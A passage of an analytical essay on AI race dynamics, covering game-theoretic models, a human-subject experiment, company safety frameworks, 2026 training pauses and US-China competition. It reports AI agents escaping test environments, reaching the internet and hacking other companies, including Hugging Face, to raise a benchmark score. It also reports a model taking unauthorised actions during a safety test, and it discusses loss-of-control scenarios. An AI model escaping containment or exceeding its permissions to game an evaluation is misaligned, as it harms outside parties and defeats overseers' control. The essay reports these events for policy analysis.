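### More than two developers

Most of Fudenberg and Koh's results are for two firms. Their result about irreversible stopping under perfect observation extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows that the others will see it and stop too. It is less clear whether pacing would survive among many firms that see each other's progress late, because each would have to rely on more rivals, like a hunter in a stag hunt with many partners.

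Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares different numbers of competing companies, or labs. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, and keeps to it. Labs that finish early have a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab would ruin them all. The scenario begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Its main numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are assumptions and not estimates:

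| | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **One common rule for every lab** | 69 | 6% |
| **Three labs, if speed didn't affect the prize** | 55 | 12% |
| **Two racing labs** | 27.7 | 53% |
| **Three racing labs** | 18 | 75% |
| **Four or five racing labs** | 14.6 | 81% |

The labs race because each hopes to win the prize and because each counts only its own losses from a catastrophe, although its speed endangers the others too. If speed no longer affected the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the fall that a common rule would achieve. If the labs still competed for the prize but each also bore the losses it risked causing the others, the chance would fall to 33 per cent. Removing the contest after that would account for only 39 per cent of the fall under the common rule. Because the two causes multiply each other,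 no single percentage measures how much of the danger comes from rivalry.

Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore assumes that three labs race and can't be evidence that they will. It is more useful for studying what would change their speed. For example, if every lab had to raise the share it spends on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, racing labs would use some of the extra safety to go faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6 per cent. Adding a common rule on capability research would lower that chance to 4.1 per cent.

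In the table, adding a lab doesn't create extra danger unless the labs change their speed. If each new lab brings its own danger, labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in all of Gan's examples with one to five labs.

Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published its capability findings at once. No lab could then get ahead, so none would gain by racing, and the labs would slow to the speed of the common rule. In practice, labs would publish late or hold some findings back, and foreign rivals could use them. But the result fits the rest of the theory, because it removes the chance of getting ahead without making anyone less selfish. (Models of governments that choose whether to race or pause, such as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), belong to a later section.)

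### Developers who copy what works

Real developers may copy whatever has worked for others instead of calculating an equilibrium. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built an evolutionary model of an AI race on this idea in *To regulate or not*. They worked out the conditions under which safe behaviour is best for everyone and those under which it would spread, which can be quite different.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose teams meet in pairs and compete for a prize worth 1. Unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, but each has a probability p of a setback that makes it lose everything. Two safe teams share the prize and get 0.5 each per unit of time. Two unsafe teams finish sooner and get 0.75(1 − p) each, so teams do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when p is above about 33 per cent. But an unsafe team that meets a safe one wins the prize and gets 1.5(1 − p),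 while the safe team gets nothing. If half the teams are safe, a safe team averages 0.25 and an unsafe one 1.125(1 − p), so safe behaviour spreads only if p is above about 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, teams copy one another and end up racing, although they would all do better if they were all safe.

Han and colleagues also extended the model to more than two teams, and compared disasters that harm only the team responsible with disasters that harm everyone.

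### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar game. They paired participants online, with each playing a company racing against the other, and analysed the choices of 338 people. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie.

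A winner could still have a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For players who make the same choice in every round of an average race, the rules give roughly these payoffs:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
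| **10%** | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| **60%** | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| **90%** | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10 per cent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and players lose nothing by both choosing it. At 60 and 90 per cent, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player does better by matching the rival's choice. For players who can react to each other, Fernández Domingos and Han calculated that starting with Unsafe and then copying the rival is an equilibrium at 60 per cent. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium among the four strategies they compared is to start with Safe and then copy the rival.

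Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would choose Safe more often at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent. They found no significant difference, and people often chose Unsafe at every level. They also predicted that people who disliked risk in a separate task would choose Unsafe less often, but attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either.

When Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players tended to follow their rivals. For a player who was level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 80 to 90 per cent higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This fits the idea that one developer's risk-taking can make others take risks, though players may also have been responding to earlier rounds.

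The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates instead link a larger lead to slightly more Unsafe choices.

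Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model that reproduced the broad pattern across the three levels of risk. It fitted the data best when the simulated players copied successful strategies only weakly and sometimes switched at random. This suggests that people's choices were quite noisy, so the fit only modestly supports the model's explanation.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how often people would have chosen Unsafe without one. Players could also ruin only themselves, so the results offer little evidence on whether a shared disaster would restrain developers. Players saw their rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk after every round, while an AI company often has to guess what a competitor is building. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies and gives the decisions to language models, which followed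 more extreme policies than people did.

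## What have AI companies done under pressure from rivals?

Well before the delays of 2026, AI companies had written down what they might do about a careless rival. The largest ones publish safety frameworks, in which they promise to test their models for dangerous abilities and to add safeguards as those abilities grow. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could relax its own requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm what had happened, announce the change and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written in its own framework that its use of some safeguards might depend on whether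 other developers adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's clause lets it lower its safeguards towards those of its most careless rival, as long as they stay stronger than the rival's. If OpenAI required safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a rival released a similar model with safeguards rated 3, OpenAI could go as low as 4. The clause is easiest to defend when one careless release is enough to create the danger. If anyone can already get help with a bioweapon from the rival's model, OpenAI protects few people by refusing to give it. The clause is harder to defend for models that might escape their developers' control, because each badly guarded model is one more that could escape.

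Anthropic, the maker of Claude, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The original 2023 version committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In the new version, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its promise to delay a dangerous model now applied mainly when it had a significant lead.

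That condition makes sense for a company that wants to reduce the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading firm makes everyone safer by slowing down, while a firm level with its rival can do little to improve safety alone. But a company that cared only about staying ahead would choose the same condition, because with a big enough lead it could slow down and still be first.

### The employees' statement

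In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. One of the companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the breach rattled even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a leading advocate of faster AI development.

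The same month, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, so that the option would exist, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

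The companies' leaders supported the statement, along with the many staff who signed it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours.

Axios called the companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, made the same comparison in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations that September. He thought neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. But a company that would slow down once it had that assurance is in a stag hunt, because in a prisoner's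 dilemma it would keep racing even with it.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a reason for signing that also fits the stag hunt. He said the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need a way to coordinate. Common knowledge can supply the assurance that players in a stag hunt need. But no AI company has yet had proof that all its rivals are holding back, so it remains uncertain which game the companies are playing.

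### Delays at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their work at least five times in the second half of 2026:

| When | Company | What it held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By mid-August** | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face breach |
| **Disclosed in early September** | Anthropic | Several weeks of training on unreleased models | Two incidents reported in late July |
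| **September** | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | An agent's escape from a training environment |
| **Late September** | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |
| **Late November** | Anthropic | At least six weeks of pretraining for its next model | No particular incident |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Pretraining comes earlier, when the model learns to predict text.

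OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that new security rules caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". For every 100 units of computing power that OpenAI monitored, the monitoring used about 20 more. A rival can avoid this extra computing by watching its models less closely. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters it was important to start building tools to coordinate the pace of AI development across companies and countries.

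Anthropic did not follow at first. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, it had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. In early September it disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. In one of the incidents behind that pause, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic disclosed the pause weeks after the incidents, so rivals who didn't know about it had no reason to hold back in return.

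Four of the five delays followed an accident or a failed test at the company that slowed down, and none was clearly a response to a rival's restraint. This fits the prediction that developers hold back when the danger looks large, even without an agreement. But accidents also alarm customers, governments and employees, so a delay after one can be good for business. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom argued that more researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused. He expected the length of such pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it was for companies to check their models' alignment.

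Others doubted that voluntary pauses were worth much. Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, called OpenAI's announcement "the case for safety by press release", tbreak reported. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the September pause also came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Companies have a reason to emphasise such sacrifices, which make them look responsible. Outsiders also can't see the schedule a company would otherwise have followed, so they can't tell how much of a delay came from caution.

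### Amodei's September essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that two developments had changed his mind about the speed of AI progress. The first was that AI had begun to advance much faster over the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet.

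Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access like an employee's, to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law might prevent this. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two depended on other companies and on governments. Amodei presented coordination as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

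Within 24 hours, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him, according to Martin. Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said pacing did not mean stopping. He also warned against letting the power of AI concentrate in a few organisations, Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, responded favourably. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already taken a similar position. A Google researcher, commenting on the employees' statement in July, had named him among the leaders who publicly supported being able to slow down.

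Agreeing did not commit anyone to a particular speed, and the details were harder to agree on. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals the industry had discussed. It predicted that the company would soon find out how difficult it was to get every leading developer to agree.

AI stocks fell in the days after the essay. The fall is weak evidence about whether investors would punish a company for slowing down alone, because the essay called for the whole industry to slow down, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded yet. Altman had just said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public. *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) noted that the delay might give Anthropic more room for its own sale. Anthropic went ahead and raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record, and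 its shares began trading on 19 November.

### November's releases and Anthropic's delay

OpenAI accepted another setback at the end of September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, about a week after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2.

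The calls for restraint had not visibly slowed progress by then. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 scored 174 on an index that combines many tests, up from the previous record of 169 and ahead of the earlier trend. The score only roughly indicates what the companies did after September, since much of the work on these models may have come earlier.

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted to make the model harder to steal and better aligned, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of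 its next AI model*, reported that dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security and monitoring work, and that more than 100 others were now joining them from the teams that build models.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading American AI companies were "rarely more than a few months apart". If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half its lead, provided its rivals kept going and it did not make up the time later.

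Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help build better ones. Amodei suggested an industry-wide wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. If a company finished such a model every three months, a 14-day wait would keep each one out of this research for about 15 per cent of the time before the next arrived, a 60-day wait for about 66 per cent, and a 90-day wait for almost all of it. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because the older model could still help. So Anthropic was willing to try alone a much weaker version of the rule it wanted for everyone, as one would expect of a company afraid of falling behind. It called the short wait an experiment, so it may also have wanted to find out whether the rule worked.

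OpenAI replied the same day with its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wanted companies to agree on thresholds and to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. They argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind. But as Constantin pointed out, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, the proposal does little to reassure a company that fears its rivals will cheat.

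Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. If investors had thought the company would lose its place among the leaders because of a six-week delay, the price should have fallen. They may have seen the delay as short, or as a sign that the next model would sell better to cautious customers. But one morning's price is weak evidence, because the shares had traded for less than two weeks and other news could have moved them. Over the weekend, for example, rumours had circulated that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption.

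### Fear, profit and the advantages of incumbency

Companies might behave in these ways because they fear falling behind, want profits, or think the world is safer if they lead. Critics add that established companies want rules that suit them.

Public support for a joint slowdown is weak evidence of which of these motives a company has, because any of them could lead to it. A frightened company wants its rivals to stop catching up. A slowdown can also help the leader keep its position, or help a company that has fallen behind by making the leader wait. Even a company that cares only about money might welcome a spending limit that also bound its rivals, as the families competing for the meadow would have.

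A company that resists limits only because it fears its rivals should welcome a rule that binds them all. In September, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents. If Bores is right about the lobbying, OpenAI must have some reason besides fear of rivals for resisting outside limits, unless it thought the bills were badly written or wouldn't cover some of its competitors.

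The two companies' decisions about selling shares are harder to interpret. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but argued that it mattered less to him than his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". The sale shows that Anthropic valued the money more than what it would have gained by waiting. But $81 billion can also pay for computing power and staff, so a company motivated only by fear of falling behind would want it too. OpenAI's decision to wait is better evidence that something besides rivalry and profit affects what these companies do, although it may also have expected a low price after its recent series of accidents.

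Karpf's main complaint was that Amodei wants people to trust the AI industry to regulate itself. In Karpf's view, every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which he thought was winning the race. The government would require other companies to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already had. He also doubted that evaluators inside the company would be independent. The law requires banks to have supervisors in their offices, but evaluators invited in by an AI company may hope for a job there, especially if it pays several times as much. This objection matters even if Anthropic's motives are good, because embedded evaluators can reassure a rival only if the rival believes them.

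Self-interest of this kind explains the evaluators better than the November delay, which gave up time without requiring anything of competitors. It also doesn't explain why Amodei wants AI companies to stay liable for harm even when they comply with new safety laws, since that would expose a large company to expensive lawsuits. Karpf wrote before either of these, and his argument fits the September essay best.

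The belief that one's own lead is good for the world is the hardest motive to tell apart from fear. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which it shows that careful practices are possible and others copy them. He tells new hires to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in those practices. If so, competition for staff can spread safety measures as well as undermine them. The journalist Beatrice Nolan saw signs of this in September, when the two companies seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers.

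Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that being ahead induces others to race towards superintelligence too, and that Anthropic could still set an example from second or joint first place. Whether Anthropic stays ahead out of fear or a sense of responsibility makes little difference to a rival, because the rival falls behind either way.

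We could tell the two motives apart by seeing whether a company accepts a slowdown that lets others catch up. A company that only fears being overtaken could accept being level if it could check that its rivals would stop there, but one that thinks its own leadership protects the world would have a reason to refuse. Anthropic's delay is a small step towards such a test, but the company announced it when it was at or near the top of the rankings. Two weeks earlier, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) had ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Extending the delay in January would be a bigger sacrifice if a rival had moved ahead by then.

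## Are the United States and China in a security dilemma over AI?

Amodei's American rivals quickly endorsed his September essay on slowing down AI, but Beijing responded with hostility. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Amodei thought a Chinese lead would endanger the whole world, while an American lead would give American companies time to be careful.

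Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to the essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The person asking everyone to slow down also wanted to keep China behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to the most advanced computing power.

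### What each government fears

Each government fears depending on the other. In Lee's words, each wants "to make sure the other side cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them". The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan said the United States and its allies must win the AI race, and President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins". China's commerce ministry accuses the United States of trying to monopolize the AI industry.

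The chip controls have the main features of a security dilemma. The same chips can train a medical model or a military one, so the United States can't block the dangerous uses without blocking the harmless ones, and China can't tell whether the aim is to protect America or to hold China back. Each side's response can then look to the other like proof of bad intentions. In early September, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies used distillation. Losing access to chips gives a company more reason to distil, though companies may also do it to save money.

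Fear may not be the two countries' main motive. A neutral actor would stop competing if its safety were certain, and the Trump administration says it wants "global AI dominance", which goes beyond safety. China's leaders may have similar ambitions that they don't announce. American policy has also been inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues pointed out in October 2026 that Washington had repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In November it tightened them again.

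The two governments kept talking throughout:

| 2026 | Cooperation | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| **September** | They agree to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents | Trump resists new guardrails, to preserve the American lead |
| **November** | They agree on "minimum guardrails" and on keeping humans involved in military decisions that use AI | The United States tightens its limits on advanced AI chips, and Trump opposes global AI rules |

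CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September summit in Washington produced no major breakthroughs, though the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

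Trump and President Xi Jinping reached the November agreements at a meeting in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported the guardrails, and Bessent described the understanding about military decisions in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that, at the same gathering, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump rejected global regulation.

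None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, much as better radar would help Schelling's crews tell seagulls from bombers. But the channel does little to reduce a government's fear of falling behind.

The two governments even use different names for the dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the White House's name is not evidence that the two governments are negotiating about machines far more capable than people.

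### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. Neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China does not talk or act in public as if it were trying to build superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

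*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) had earlier given similar reasons for thinking that nobody was racing yet. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match the most competent people at every kind of mental work.) Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight, meaning anyone could download them. A government that thought AI would decide who ruled the world would probably not let its rivals download its country's leading models.

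Other evidence supports the opposite view. In October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that an American pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited the Chinese technology company Alibaba's plan to develop superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Alibaba is a company, not the Chinese government, but companies also do most American AI development. Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable.

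China's public restraint is also weaker evidence than it may seem. A government that was behind would have good reason to call for cooperation and hide any crash programme. China's open-weight models are ambiguous too, because a follower can give models away to win customers from the leader. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that China is openly racing to superintelligence, but it can't rule out a secret effort. The case for an American race also doesn't require China to be racing already, since its supporters may expect China to start later.

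### The case for racing and the replies

The best-known argument for racing comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage. Large numbers of AI systems could speed up science and industry, and a country with much better technology could defeat everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this a decisive strategic advantage, or enough power to take control of all one's rivals. If an authoritarian government gained this advantage, no outside power could stop it from abolishing elections and controlling people everywhere, perhaps permanently.

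Supporters of racing also respond to concerns about safety. Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a comfortable lead could give up part of it to work longer on alignment when the danger was greatest, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Alignment researchers may also need advanced models, both to study and to use as research assistants, in which case slowing AI development would slow safety research too.

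One reply is that a small lead may not bring dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI capability as a series of levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Leads that large may be hard to build, because followers can copy the leader's models by distilling or stealing them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security at 2 or 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, where a developer at level 5 can keep out the best-funded state hackers.

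The biggest uncertainty is whether AI will start to improve itself so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes enormous. Even then, a country would need to turn better software into military power, which may depend more on how many drones and other weapons it can build than on its software. Fearon argued in a 2025 RAND volume that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligent opponent. If he is right, a country that loses the race could still deter the winner from conquering it.

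If Chinese developers can steal or distil whatever American companies build, faster American progress speeds up China as well. The United States would then have taken more risk without gaining much of a lead. Aschenbrenner's plan for safety also looks weaker if leads are short, because a careful country can't count on having a lead to trade for safety.

Rendall and colleagues add other dangers of racing, including that the United States might lose and that the race could lead to war. A race would encourage countries to automate military decisions, perhaps including the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Because inspectors can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, both sides may overestimate their chances of winning. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status could already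 lead to a war between the United States and China.

The third danger is that people lose control of AI, in which case neither country wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why speed makes this more likely. If each generation of AI lasts twelve months, researchers have twelve months to study it and use it for safety work. If a race cuts that to six months, they reach each new level of capability having done less safety research. Testing is also less useful in a race, because a country that can't risk stopping gains little from learning that its next model is dangerous.

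Rendall and colleagues note that even if AI were aligned, an American monopoly could empower a dictator inside the United States. Aschenbrenner's plan also assumes that China would accept American terms without first starting a war, and that an American government with a lead would use it to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

### Four versions of the payoffs

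Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how these arguments change the game. They start with the payoffs as supporters of racing see them, and then change one payoff at a time. The numbers are the value to one country of each outcome:

| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. The case for racing** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
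| **2. A mutual race is more dangerous** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **3. A lone racer may not gain dominance** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
| **4. Cooperation brings extra benefits** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

In the first version, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. In the second, a mutual race is worth only 1, but that is still better than holding back alone. Both countries still race, and they end up worse off than in the first version. Convincing leaders that a race is dangerous may therefore not be enough to stop one.

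In the third version, racing alone is worth no more than mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true only if "dominant" means strictly better in every case, because racing still never does worse than holding back. If the rival holds back, both choices are worth 3. If the rival races, racing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race.

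In the fourth version, if p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 5p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Restraint is therefore better when p is above one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intended only the ranking of the outcomes to matter, so this threshold is illustrative, not an estimate.

Since holding back alone is the worst outcome in all four versions, the type of game depends on whether a country prefers racing alone to mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation could produce shared safety research, safeguards against misuse and a lower risk of war. But anyone who doubts that the two countries can cooperate will also doubt that mutual restraint is worth 5.

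The game can also become a stag hunt without those benefits. A country that races alone can lose control of its AI too, but the tables account for this danger only by lowering the value of a mutual race. If the danger also lowered the value of racing alone from 3 to 2.5 in the third version, mutual restraint would be the best outcome. Each country would then need to be more than two-thirds sure that the other would show restraint before doing so itself.

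Some people might rank a mutual race below being dominated if they thought the race would probably end in human extinction. If a mutual race is worth −1, a country in the fourth version should hold back whatever its rival does. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite preference. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that officials who share that preference might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

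### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) calculates how bad losing control would have to be before two self-interested countries stopped developing superintelligence. In its model, each country either races or pauses. If a racing country wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that its AI escapes control, a figure loosely based on surveys of experts. If a pausing country wins, there is no such risk, but pausing makes it less likely to win.

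A safe win is worth 1 to the winner. If the winner takes everything, the loser gets 0. Losing control costs both countries C, so C = 2 means that the disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good. For two equally capable countries, the paper's formulas give these results:

| | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| **Winner takes all, capability usually decides who wins** | 1.6 | 8.9 |
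| **Winner takes all, luck matters more** | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| **Loser keeps 30 per cent of the value, capability usually decides** | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two figures in each row, the countries are in a stag hunt, where either racing or pausing can last. A larger role for luck in deciding the winner favours a pause, because cutting corners then improves a country's chances less. A smaller prize for winning also favours a pause, so the argument that a lead may not bring dominance is relevant here too.

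The results change if one country is ahead. Suppose capability usually decides the winner, the winner takes all, and the leader is ahead by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that racing adds to a country's capability. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races. American opponents of a pause fear this outcome. In the model the leader pauses anyway, because it still has a 62 per cent chance of winning and racing would add too much danger. But someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as losing control would assign a low value to C, and would want the United States to race.

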